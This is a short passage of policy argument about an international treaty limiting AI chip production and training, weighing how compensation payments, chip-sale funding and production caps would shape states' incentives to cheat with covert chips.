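Funding the payments from chip sales would also create bad incentives, because recipients would want whatever cap raised the most money, which might not be the safest one. Paying only the states capable of advanced training would reward others for becoming capable, but equal payments to 190 countries would be far too small to deter the few tempted to cheat.

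Finally, opponents can point out that the cap on chip production creates much of the problem that the payments are supposed to solve. Without a cap, covert chips would earn no scarcity rent, so nobody would have a commercial reason to make them. A treaty that limited training but not chip production would avoid that incentive, but inspectors would have far more chips to watch.
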